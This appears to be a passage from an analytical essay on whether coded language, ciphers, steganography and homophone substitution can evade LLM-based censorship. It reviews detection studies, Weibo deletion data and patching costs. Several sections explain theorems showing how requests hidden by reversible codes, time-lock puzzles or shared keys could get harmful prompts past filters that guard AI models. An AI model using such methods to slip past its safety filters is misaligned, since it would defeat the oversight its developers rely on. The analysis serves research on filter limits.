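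A model may be able to judge a text without understanding the coded expressions in it. Wan and colleagues had models guess how many stars each reviewer had given. GPT-5-mini's average squared error was 0.52 on ordinary reviews, 0.68 on coded ones, and 0.65 when the coded expressions were blanked out. GPT-5-mini therefore learned nothing from the codes, but it could guess the rating almost as well from the rest of the review. Disguising one word in a plainly angry post probably doesn't hide the anger.

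### Telling the model what to look for

An operator who asks a model to find coded language can also explain in the prompt how codes work. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a study for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, measured how much this helps. The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, all in English and written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators found coded language in 45% of them, a high share because the researchers deliberately included posts likely to contain it.

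The researchers sorted the codes into 11 classes by how a reader recovers the meaning, regardless of the subject or the writer's motive. They gave three LLMs the same instructions and the same four examples, with or without descriptions of the classes. The models had to decide whether each post contained coded language and mark the coded words (spans). The researchers repeated the test on 800 of Wan's Chinese reviews without adapting the descriptions to Chinese. Each cell below gives the result without the descriptions, then with them.

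| Model | Accuracy, English posts | Accuracy, Chinese reviews | Span precision, English | Span precision, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 58.3% → 70.0% | 79.1% → 70.7% | 39.8% → 53.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 71.9% → 80.7% | 74.6% → 72.0% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 54.9% → 62.9% | 68.3% → 71.3% | 45.1% → 59.4% |

Accuracy rose for every model in both languages. The Chinese scores started low. Without the descriptions, GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than the 51% a model would have got by always answering "not coded". Span precision rose for all three models on the Chinese reviews, but it fell for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 on the English posts, so a larger share of the words they marked there were not coded.

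A description of coded language helps a model only if it is broad enough. Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older classifications, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate on the English posts than it was with no classification.

The next table gives the share of English posts that GPT-5.4 caught for each kind of code. These results suggest which codes are most likely to be detected.

| How the code works | Posts | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
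|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Sound-alikes | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Initials and clipped words | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Ciphers and other reversible rules | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Ordinary word, phrase or number with an agreed meaning | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Blended or rebuilt words | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Nicknames for people and companies | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Euphemism and vagueness | 135 | 65% | 76% |
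| Metaphor and association | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Emoji and symbols | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language or script | 10 | 40% | 80% |

Recall for ciphers rose from 59% to 95%. A capable model that knows what kind of cipher to expect can often solve a simple one without knowing anything about the people who wrote it. Recall for ordinary words with agreed meanings also rose, but only to 71%, the lowest figure in the last column. Nothing in the word "kitchen" reveals that it stands for "town square". The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older classifications, since the researchers defined these classes themselves, but that shouldn't affect the difference between ciphers and agreed meanings.

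Inventing a new kind of code may also be hard. About 15% of the 1,737 coded expressions in the English posts combined two or more mechanisms, such as a set of initials turned into numbers. Firoozfar and colleagues take this as a sign that new codes often recombine old mechanisms. If so, new codes are easier to decode for a model that can already decode the old ones.

None of this makes a good automatic censor yet. With the descriptions, GPT-5.4 caught 77% of coded English posts and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, up from 7%. Coded language can be very rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews and found it in only 19. At GPT-5.4's English error rates, a search of those reviews would produce about 15 correct flags and 537 wrong ones. Political posts in China may contain far more codes than restaurant reviews do, which would improve the ratio. The models were tested only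 on detecting codes. A censor would still have to work out what each code meant, because people also use codes to be funny or polite.

### Looking up the code

A model that doesn't know a piece of slang can search for it. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 974 Chinese expressions that look innocent but have acquired a harmful meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low status. One of its categories, "sensitive topics", includes indirect references to political issues. Two of the researchers work at China's national computer emergency response centre, so the research has some connection to the state.

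The researchers tested a range of systems on 490 harmful sentences containing such slang. Baidu's commercial moderation service caught none of them, Perspective caught 6%, and the best of the other Chinese services caught 26%. General-purpose LLMs did better, and newer ones tended to catch more. GPT-4o caught 56%, Qwen3-Max 86% and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model from 2024 to search the web when it met a term it might not know. Its detection rate rose from 62% to 93% overall, and from 52% to 94% for terms it had not known beforehand. It wrongly flagged only about two of 134 sentences that used slang harmlessly.

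So a censor doesn't need to retrain its classifier every time people invent a word, which removes much of the advantage of using new words. But the test included only terms whose harmful meaning already appeared on the first page of Google's results. Cui and colleagues required this so that a term counted as harmful only once the public had settled on its meaning. Their 94% is therefore weak evidence about a code that is three days old, or one that a single town uses. In a small version of Law's authoritarian data problem, a censor that deletes every explanation of a code may also delete what its own classifier would have looked up, unless it keeps a copy.

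A writer who disguises a text may make it unreadable to people before it gets past the model. Fillies and colleagues tested this by having models both classify the disguised COVID-19 statements and reconstruct the original words. It took an average of 2.7 code words per statement to get half the statements past GPT-4o-mini, but in 60% of cases a single code word was enough to stop the model from recovering the original. The model could usually reconstruct respelled words, but it usually flagged them too. All seven models they tested showed broadly the same trade-off between disguise and detection, though not for every kind of disguise.

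Fillies and colleagues measured comprehension only on models, using code words that no community had agreed on. If people read the way GPT-4o-mini does, there would be hardly any texts that readers understand and classifiers miss. But they expect groups with shared references to understand much more heavily disguised text. The people in the town would easily understand "kitchen", even though GPT-4o-mini could make little of it.

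Misspellings, simple ciphers and well-known slang are unlikely to work for long, because models can increasingly solve them or look them up. Local or very new meanings attached to ordinary words are more promising. They also meet part of the need for consistency more easily than adversarial examples do. An adversarial example may rely on a quirk that the next model lacks, but if the local meaning of "kitchen" has never appeared in public text, no model has learned it from there, and asking the same model again won't reveal it.

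Such codes are worst at covering many different texts. "Kitchen" helps only with posts about the square, and the town would need other code words for the mayor, the contractor and the police. People who have never met would have to learn all of them somewhere, and each new post would give the classifier more context for inferring what they mean.

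## Mathematical limits on filters and the role of shared secrets

The evasion techniques described so far work because a classifier lacks some skill or fact, which its operator can usually supply. An unpatchable technique would have to work even against a classifier that reads as well as anyone. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems that seem to show such techniques are possible. Both groups considered filters around an AI model that can decode hidden instructions, so some steps of their proofs may not hold when a censor filters posts between people.

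### Programs and reversible codes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a censorship mechanism as a function *f* that lets a text *x* through if it belongs to a set *P* of permissible texts, and otherwise replaces it with some permissible text *r*, such as "I am unable to answer":

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\in P\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They call it "censorship" when AI developers filter what users ask a model and what it answers, so most of their mechanisms are what earlier sections called safety classifiers. A syntactic mechanism checks for a pattern, such as a word on a list. Their theorems are about semantic mechanisms, which depend on what the text means.

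No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. If such a checker existed, a developer could take any program that deletes nothing and add a last line that deletes the files. The new program would reach that line only if the original program finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

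*Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024), the conference version of the paper, concludes that judging text by its semantic content is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always gets it right. The proof supports a narrower claim. It covers programs running on machines with unlimited memory, which do not exist, as Glukhov and colleagues concede. It does not cover text that isn't a program, such as a post about a bridge. It also rules out only a checker that never errs. A censor who tolerates wrong flags can easily build a checker that blocks every program it cannot verify.

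Glukhov and colleagues' other argument, about reversible codes, is more relevant to posts. A reversible code is a rule that turns each text into a different one and that anyone who knows it can undo. They assume that the AI model can apply any such code, that the filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind, and that a banned text is still banned after encoding if the recipient can decode it.

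Suppose the filter allows "The soup is good tonight" and bans "Meet in the square at six". Some reversible code swaps these two sentences and leaves all others unchanged. The user may know that code, in which case the sentence about soup is a call to meet, so the filter has to ban it too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence the filter allows, so a filter that bans any sentence must ban them all.

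The proof's weak point is that it treats any text that could be a coded message as if it were one, when almost no one who writes about soup is writing in code. The theorem therefore shows that a filter can't certify a text as harmless, but the filter can still make good guesses. Glukhov and colleagues add that an attacker rarely knows in advance which texts a filter will allow, and so would have to fall back on a general-purpose cipher. Many ciphers turn sentences into gibberish, which a censor can ban without decoding it.

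Codes work better between people than between a person and a chatbot. A chatbot's user has to explain the code to the model, so a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together has access to the explanation. The paper acknowledges that its theorem doesn't cover such filters. Two friends have to meet first, but they can then agree on a code in person, where no filter can intercept it. After that, if the censor allows them even two different posts, they can send each other a yes or a no.

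Glukhov and colleagues also argue that harmless pieces can add up to something banned, which a filter will miss if it sees only one conversation at a time. This argument applies less well to social media, because a platform's censor can read every post by every user and put the pieces together.

### Readers with more time than the filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do without the prior agreement. Their main theorem relies on a difference in computing time, and on the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can make quickly but that nobody can solve quickly, however many computers they use. A design from 1996 asks for the value of

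$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=p\,q$$

where *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The solver has to start with *r* and square it *t* times in a row, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker knows *p* and *q*, which allows a shortcut: replace the exponent 2^*t* by its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, with *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 55 each time, and gets 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 40, gets the remainder 24, and computes 2²⁴ mod 55, which is also 16. The shortcut hardly matters for ten squarings, but for a billion it saves nearly all the work. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from *n*.

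Nobody has proved that such puzzles are as hard as they seem. A quantum computer could break this design, though newer designs might withstand one.

The proof relies on the random choices a language model makes as it writes. Ball and colleagues replace these choices with a puzzle, scrambled to look random, and a harmful request that only the puzzle's answer can decrypt. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. They then imagine an AI model that recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the text, takes the time to solve the puzzle, and carries out the request. No filter that runs much faster than this model can distinguish such prompts from innocent ones.

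The theorem shows that such a model could exist, but not whether existing models behave this way. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological", but argue that an outside filter has no access to the internals of the model it guards, so it has to work for every possible model, including a contrived one. The theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model, because that filter could solve the puzzle too.

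*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the paper, draws the practical conclusion that developers must use about as much computation for filtering as for the model itself. A separate theorem about filters that check a model's answers holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model, but only if whoever uses the answer can spend more time on it than the filter can.

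A censor usually has more computing power than the reader it is trying to block, because its classifier runs in a data centre and the reader has a phone. AI developers, by contrast, put small filters around large models. Llama Guard 4, one of the filters that Ball and colleagues mention, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots.

The censor, however, has to check everyone's posts. Suppose that unlocking a post takes ten minutes on one processor, and that people publish 100 million posts a day. A censor would need about 700,000 processors running constantly to unlock them all. But strangers can't tell which posts contain a puzzle either, and if somebody publicly announces which post to unlock, the censor needs to unlock only that one. The puzzle therefore helps only readers who learned privately where to look, which again requires the prior agreement that Ball and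 colleagues had removed.

Another theorem in the 2025 version still holds. If the sender and the model share a secret key, no filter can distinguish the sender's prompts from innocent ones in a feasible amount of time, even a filter more powerful than the model. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The model's only role is to decode the message, so a friend with the key and a decoding program could take its place.

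### Hiding a message in ordinary text

Two friends who used such a key would be practising steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking text. A censor can see that a message has been encrypted even without being able to read it, whereas steganography hides the fact that there is a message. If the friends hide a message in a post about soup, a classifier that labels the post as being about soup is still correct.

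Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave the standard measure of how well this works. The censor sees a text and has to decide whether it is ordinary or carries a message. Let *P*_C(*x*) be the probability that ordinary writing produces the text *x*, and *P*_S(*x*) the probability that somebody hiding a message produces it. The measure is the divergence between the two distributions:

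$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A system with zero divergence is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense.

Suppose that posts differ only in whether they end with a full stop or an exclamation mark, and that ordinary writers use each half the time. Two friends agree that a full stop means 0 and an exclamation mark means 1. They encrypt their message first, so that the 0s and 1s are equally common and follow no pattern. Both distributions are now 50–50, and

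$$D=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5}=0$$

Any detector that flags a share *a* of ordinary posts must flag the same share of the friends' posts, because they look the same. If half of all posts carry messages, the detector classifies ½(1 − *a*) + ½*a* = ½ of posts correctly, which is no better than random guessing.

If ordinary writers use full stops 90% of the time, the friends' posts stand out:

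$$D=0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53$$

A detector that flags every post with an exclamation mark now correctly classifies 90% of ordinary posts and 50% of the friends' posts, or 70% overall if the two are equally common. Small differences also add up over several posts, so a detector that sees ten posts by each writer and flags anyone with three or more exclamation marks is right about 94% of the time.

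The friends could use an encoding with exclamation marks only 10% of the time, but each post would then carry less information. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that keeps the divergence at zero and approaches the maximum rate, which is the entropy of ordinary writing. In this example the entropy is 0.47 bits per post, so a 20-letter message at five bits per letter would take more than 210 posts. Real posts can carry much more because they vary in many more ways than their last character.

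Outside such examples, the problem is harder because nobody knows the distribution of ordinary posts, though a language model's word probabilities approximate it. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) applies Cachin's measure to text written by a language model. Its claim that steganography makes it impossible for censors to suppress such messages is too strong. A hidden message can match the model's distribution perfectly and still read nothing like the writing of its supposed author, and a censor who has that person's last 500 posts can compare them. The difference between the model's writing and people's posts may shrink as more people let chatbots write for them.

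*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) proves that secure steganography requires one-way functions and the ability to produce samples of ordinary text. The sender doesn't need to know the exact probabilities. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper) points out that anyone who communicates is already a source of samples.

These guarantees cover only detection. Von Ahn and Hopper stress that their methods do not withstand an adversary who tries to disrupt the hidden message. For example, a platform that standardized the punctuation of every post would erase the friends' message without detecting it.

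*How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general limit. If the censor sees the method first and can then choose what ordinary text looks like, some choice will always defeat the method while leaving ordinary text a good deal of variety. So steganography is unpatchable only while the censor doesn't control how people write.

Horel and colleagues also found a way round this in a special case. They imagine a state that makes everyone use encryption it provides and keeps all the keys, so it can read every message. Two people who have never met can still set up a hidden channel if the encryption is secure against outsiders. This works because encrypting a message involves random choices, which the citizens' own computers make.

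### When the sender and reader need a secret

The literature appears to disagree about whether steganography needs a shared secret. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* concludes that perfect security does not require one. Von Ahn and Hopper write that secure steganography is impossible without one against a censor with unlimited computing power.

The punctuation example shows how to reconcile them. A post can match ordinary writing exactly without any secret, as long as the hidden 0s and 1s look random. But a censor who knows the rule about full stops can read the 0s and 1s, and will find the message if they spell out a sentence. The friends need a key to make the 0s and 1s look random to the censor while still being able to read them.

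Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that perfect secrecy requires a shared key as long as the message, a result summarised in *Wiretap Channel With Causal State Information and Secure Rate-Limited Feedback* (2013). Real censors have limited computing power, so a short key can protect many messages if one-way functions exist.

Against such a censor, the sender and recipient may not need to have exchanged a secret. Von Ahn and Hopper proved that the recipient can instead publish a public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Publishing a key might attract suspicion, but the sender doesn't have to publish one. If a newspaper abroad published its key, a source who had never contacted it could send it a hidden message. This works in only one direction, so the newspaper couldn't use its key to send news to a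 million strangers.

### What a stranger can read

The post about the fallen bridge is meant for people who hold no key. There is a simple argument that no technique for such posts can be unpatchable:

1. Strangers have to work out what a post means from the post itself and from public knowledge.
2. The censor has the same post and can get the same knowledge.
3. A classifier can work out anything that a stranger can work out.
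4. The classifier can therefore work out what the post means, and flag it if the policy bans it.

Information theory has a close parallel in the wiretap channel, in which a reader and an eavesdropper each receive a noisy copy of what somebody sends. If the reader's copy *Y* is less noisy than the eavesdropper's copy *Z*, the sender can transmit secretly at a rate of up to

$$C=\max_{P_X}\big[\,I(X;Y)-I(X;Z)\,\big]$$

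where *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits that the reader's copy reveals about the transmission *X*. *The Secrecy Capacity of Cost-Constrained Wiretap Channels* (2020) includes a proof that the rate is zero if the eavesdropper has the less noisy copy. It is also zero if the two copies are equally good, which is the position of a stranger and a censor with the same public knowledge.

This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured how much noise a pun adds, but it suggests where to look for exceptions. *Physical Layer Security* (2020) describes two approaches to secrecy: give the reader a better channel than the opponent has, or build a key from shared randomness that the opponent has at least partly missed. According to *Everlasting Secrecy by Exploiting Non-Idealities of the Eavesdropper's Receiver* (2012), two people who can reply to each other in public can sometimes agree on a key this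 way even when one-way secrecy is impossible. Strangers who only read posts can't do this.

The third premise is the weakest today, because even the best models in the tests of coded language missed many posts. But this only delays the censor. If any of the censor's employees can understand a coded post as well as a stranger can, that employee can add the new code to the classifier's policy. The argument therefore holds even if the classifier needs human help.

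### Local knowledge, satire and sheer volume

The first premise doesn't hold for people who share local knowledge. If they know that "the kitchen" means the town square, they aren't strangers, and their slang works as a partial key. The key is flawed because the police may live in the town and know the slang, and because the town reuses the same word, whereas Shannon's result requires fresh key for every message.

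Local knowledge protects a group of friends much better than a protest movement, because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each person who knows the slang has an independent 1% chance of giving it away, the probability that it stays secret is 90% with ten people, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000.

Satire is not an exception, even though a satirist can address the whole country and still deny having meant anything. Suppose somebody praises a leader so lavishly that it may be mockery. If the post is statistically identical to sincere praise, given everything that is publicly known, Cachin's measure is zero and both the classifier and strangers can only guess. Strangers who do get the joke get it from the tone, the timing or the writer's history, and the censor can use all of these.

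Satire can escape the last step of the argument even when the classifier classifies it correctly, because the censor may not want to act. Banning the post may look ridiculous, and a rule that catches it may also delete sincere praise, which is a form of collateral blocking. A censor who doesn't care about looking ridiculous or losing some praise can still delete the post, as WeChat did with the joke about Xi's immortality.

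The volume of text used to protect writers better than any secret code. Edwards's *Large Language Models Will Be Great for Censorship* describes how Marx's *Capital* entered Tsarist Russia legally because the censors took it for uninteresting economics. More recently, officials who searched people's phones in Xinjiang often missed plainly offensive material. Volume protects a post from a classifier only if running the classifier on it costs more than the censor will pay.

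A classifier that interprets posts as well as an informed stranger could be expensive to run. It may need the whole thread, the writer's earlier posts and the week's news, perhaps 100,000 tokens per post instead of the 1,000 assumed earlier. At DeepSeek's 2025 price, processing 100 million posts a day this way would cost $21.9 million a day. But a post meant for strangers achieves little until many of them see it, so a censor could apply this close reading to only the most widely shared 0.1% of posts, which would cost $21,900 a day.

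By then, many people have read the post. A call to gather at six still works if the censor doesn't understand it until seven, and the argument sets no limit on how long the classifier can take. So a post for strangers can still succeed if the censor is too slow, too poor or unwilling to ban it. Because all three can change, a technique for public posts can at best be difficult to patch, which is all Edwards asked for.

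## What makes an evasion technique hard to patch

How hard a technique is to patch depends on how long the operator takes to notice it, how long a patch takes to deploy, how much the patch costs the operator, and how much innocent speech is lost when the censor blocks the technique (collateral blocking). Strictly, durability begins only once the operator knows of the technique, but the time before that is just as useful to the people who rely on it.

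An operator that notices a technique may still leave it alone. Suppose that a patch would stop *n* banned posts a day, lose *b* innocent ones and cost *c* to run. Let *v* be what stopping a banned post is worth to the operator, and *h* the harm the operator suffers from losing an innocent one. The patch is worth deploying if

$$n\,v \;>\; c + b\,h$$

Outsiders can't observe *v* or *h*, but the formula is still useful. If *h* is zero because the censor doesn't care about innocent posts, no amount of collateral blocking will protect a technique. *n* rises with the number of people who use the technique, so a patch may become worth deploying as the technique spreads from ten users to ten thousand.

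### How long censors take to notice

The best data on how quickly censors notice a topic come from Weibo in the summer of 2012. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) checked the accounts of about 3,500 users every minute, having chosen people who wrote about sensitive subjects and had already had posts deleted. For the leading topic of each day, they measured the time between its first appearance among these users and the start of heavy deletion. Weibo took 47 minutes to act on a sex scandal, less than three hours on the Beijing floods, and 22 days on posts about "corpse plants" in Dalian. These times include both noticing a topic and deciding to delete posts about it, so the censors may have seen the Dalian posts on the first day and not cared.

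Weibo also went back for posts it had missed. One pun on "Celestial Empire", a name for China, replaced a character with a lookalike that seems to contain the word "bastard". For more than three weeks, Weibo deleted at most six posts containing the pun each day, but on 22 August it deleted 14 within several minutes, some of them weeks old. Zhu and colleagues think a censor had just discovered the pun and ordered its removal everywhere. They conclude that Weibo gives low priority to two friends using a new coinage, but once it spreads, the censors block it in new posts and delete it from old ones.

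A platform is likely to notice a popular technique sooner than a rare one. Suppose it gets 100 million posts a day and has people read 10,000 of them at random, and that these readers recognise the technique when they see it. On average, they will see it once every ten days if 1,000 posts a day use it, and ten times a day if 100,000 do.

Known dissidents probably get less time than this. Weibo's censors tended to delete posts sooner when they came from users with many deleted posts. This suggests that the censors were watching those users more closely, though Zhu and colleagues could not rule out other explanations.

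### The homophone experiment

Some researchers have tried to make patching take more work. Weibo users were already evading its keyword list with homophones (words that sound alike), but a censor can add a well-known homophone to the list. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) describes a program that could choose a different homophone every time.

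For a censored keyword such as *zhengfu*, "government", the program looked up other characters pronounced *zheng* and *fu*, ignoring tone. It scored each combination by how common its characters were on Weibo, then chose at random among the 20 highest-scoring combinations. Most readers know common characters, and these characters also appear next to each other in innocent posts, so a censor who blocked the combination would block those posts too. Keywords of four or five characters were harder to protect, because strings that long rarely occur by chance and a censor could block them while blocking almost no innocent posts. The program therefore shortened their homophones to two or three characters, although this gave readers fewer clues to the original keyword.

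To test the program, the researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and used 12 new accounts to post each one again, both in its original wording and in an altered version. They watched the posts for 48 hours.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Deleted while the account was still active | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared when Weibo shut the account | 195 | 62 |
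| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Slightly more of the posts altered with homophones became visible than of the originals, and the difference was statistically significant. The altered posts that Weibo deleted lasted 3.94 hours on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the deleted originals. But Weibo censored 239 of the altered posts and 226 of the originals, counting those removed along with their accounts, and that difference was not statistically significant.

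The claim in the paper's abstract that altered posts stayed up three times longer is stronger than the data support. The average times behind it cover only posts that Weibo deleted from active accounts. Those make up 74% of the censored altered posts but only 14% of the censored originals, because most of the originals disappeared with their accounts. Weibo also deleted almost six times as many altered posts as originals from active accounts, so on that measure the homophones appear to have increased deletions. The experiment is decent evidence that random homophones got past the keyword list more often, but weak evidence of how much longer they kept posts up.

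More than half of the unaltered posts survived too, although Weibo had censored all of them before. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors were lenient because the new accounts had no followers and many of the topics were old. People who have followers and write about urgent topics might have more of their posts censored.

The researchers also paid 22 native Chinese speakers to read the altered posts, three per post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty understanding the content. However, the instructions told them that homophones had replaced some words, which an ordinary Weibo user wouldn't know. The readers guessed all the original keywords in only 30% of readings, and at least half the keywords in 60%, even though the researchers accepted partial matches. Some readers presumably got the gist without knowing which official or event the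 post was about, which might be enough for a complaint but not for a call to meet somewhere.

### What human readers would have cost

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues put more emphasis on the work homophones create for the censor. They searched 11.7 million ordinary posts for the homophones and found an average of 5,510 matches per censored keyword. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so each keyword's homophones would match about 47,000 innocent posts daily. A person reading 50 posts a minute would need over 15 hours to check them.

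The researchers' 422 keywords would together match nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, or about a fifth of everything posted on Weibo. Weibo would ruin its own service if it blocked all of these posts, and having people read them would take about 6,600 hours of work a day, or roughly 830 people on eight-hour shifts.

The estimate is rough. Zhu and colleagues assumed the rate of 50 posts a minute rather than measuring it, and a reader who spends 1.2 seconds on each post would probably miss a lot of homophones. Adding up the matches for each keyword also counts a post twice if it matches two keywords. But the total could also be too low, because the published pseudocode divides each keyword's matches by its number of homophones, so 47,000 may be the figure for one homophone rather than all 20.

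Even 830 extra readers might not have deterred the censors, since Chinese internet firms already employed tens of thousands of people to do this work. But hiring that many because of a single computer program would have been a large expense for one company.

### What a language model would cost

An LLM classifier can now read the posts that match a keyword. At 100 tokens per post, the 47,000 posts that match one keyword each day come to 4.7 million tokens. Reading them costs about $10 at DeepSeek's 2025 price of $2.19 per million tokens. A human reader would have to work for 66 cents an hour to match that cost. Checking the matches for all 422 keywords would take about 2 billion tokens and cost $4,300 a day.

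A hundred tokens leave little room for a policy or for reasoning. At the 1,000 tokens per post assumed in earlier sections, the daily cost rises to $43,000 and the equivalent wage to $6.57 an hour, which is much less of a bargain. An operator can avoid some of this cost because the policy is the same in every prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its cost estimates that an operator stores the model's work on the fixed part of a long prompt and reuses it.

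The doubts about the 2015 estimate matter less when a model does the reading, because however many homophones the program generates, the censor has at most 100 million posts to read. Reading them all would cost $21,900 a day at 100 tokens each. Zhu and colleagues calculated that reading everything on Weibo would take 4,200 people working in three shifts, and concluded that Weibo must be relying heavily on automation. The model would cost about $5 a day for each person it replaced.

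What remains is the cost of the model's mistakes. This table compares Weibo's options if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the innocent posts that match a homophone:

| Response | Human reading per day | Machine reading per day | Innocent posts lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every match | None | None | 19.8 million |
| Have people read every match | 6,600 hours | None | Only those the readers misjudge |
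| Have an LLM read every match and delete what it flags | None | $4,300 | 198,000 |
| Have an LLM read every match and people check its flags | 66 hours | $4,300 | Only those the readers misjudge |

If an LLM sorted the matches first and left only 1% for people to check, eight people could do the work of 830. The 1% is an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher. In the tests of coded language, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of uncoded English posts. At that rate, a censor who deleted everything flagged would delete nearly 2 million innocent posts a day. Having people check those flags instead would take 660 hours a day, which is still a tenth of the original work.

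The 2015 cost argument no longer holds in its original form, because it relied on the cost of human attention and a censor now needs little of it. Its point about innocent posts still holds, but how strongly depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how much the censor minds those errors.

### Lists, examples and written rules

A censor can patch a filter by adding a word to a list, retraining a classifier on examples, or editing a written rule. No Chinese company publishes how long these changes take, but Microsoft, which sells comparable tools to businesses, says a new blocklist entry usually takes effect within five minutes. Each entry catches only exact matches, so it works poorly against a program that picks from 20 homophones. The operator can list all 20, but then the filter blocks every innocent post that contains one of them.

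Retraining takes longer. Microsoft requires at least 50 examples to train a classifier for a new category, and a language model then generates more. Microsoft's *Custom categories (standard mode) (preview)* tells customers to allow about five to ten hours for this. For emergencies, Microsoft also offers a quicker tool that needs only a definition and a few examples and looks for text with a similar meaning. Han (2024), in *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety*, put the time to deploy it on text at about an hour.

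The need for examples might seem to protect a new technique, since a censor who has seen it twice doesn't have 50 examples. But a language model can write them. Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic does this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to permit and to ban.
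2. A language model writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates, rephrases and disguises these to make them more varied.
4. A language model also receives descriptions of known evasion techniques and writes new attacks based on them.
5. The classifier trains on all of this, together with a large stock of harmless text that teaches it what to leave alone.

A censor could use the same procedure. It could generate thousands of examples from one good description of random homophones, and it could run the 2015 program, because the program's method is published.

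Editing a written rule is faster still, because the model applies the new wording to the next post. OpenAI has an internal model that works this way. When the company releases a new product, it often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, this safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all the computing power.

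| Patch | What the operator must supply | Time to take effect | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| List entry | The exact word | About five minutes | That word, in any context |
| Quick filter | A definition and a few examples | About an hour | Text that resembles the examples in meaning |
| Retrained classifier | 50 or more examples, which a model can help write | Five to ten hours of training | Patterns that the examples share |
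| Edited rule | A sentence or two | The next post | Whatever the model can recognise from the description |

A censor can write a rule that describes an evasion method instead of listing every term it produces. The random choice among 20 homophones was meant to keep any blocklist permanently incomplete, but it offers no protection against an instruction such as "if a phrase makes no sense, check whether it sounds like a banned term". Even without such an instruction, GPT-4o handled computer-generated sound-alikes fairly well in 2024.

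Written rules have drawbacks too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies to a text at once and passed only if they were right about every policy. The two downloadable models passed 46% and 44% of the time, and OpenAI's internal model passed 52%. The test was deliberately hard, but it suggests that adding a rule for every new technique could make mistakes more likely. If a model applies each of ten rules correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

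Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and compared them with three ways of prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions to do the same job. The trained classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals in ordinary use and cost the least to run. Editing a rule is therefore best for the first few hours. An operator can then use the new rule to generate training data for a cheaper, more accurate classifier to replace the prompted model.

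If censors can deploy a rough patch in minutes and a good one in a day, an evasion technique won't last long after they notice it. Noticing it can take them much longer, as it did with the Dalian posts, so staying inconspicuous gains a technique more time than complicating the patch does.

### How much collateral blocking a patch causes

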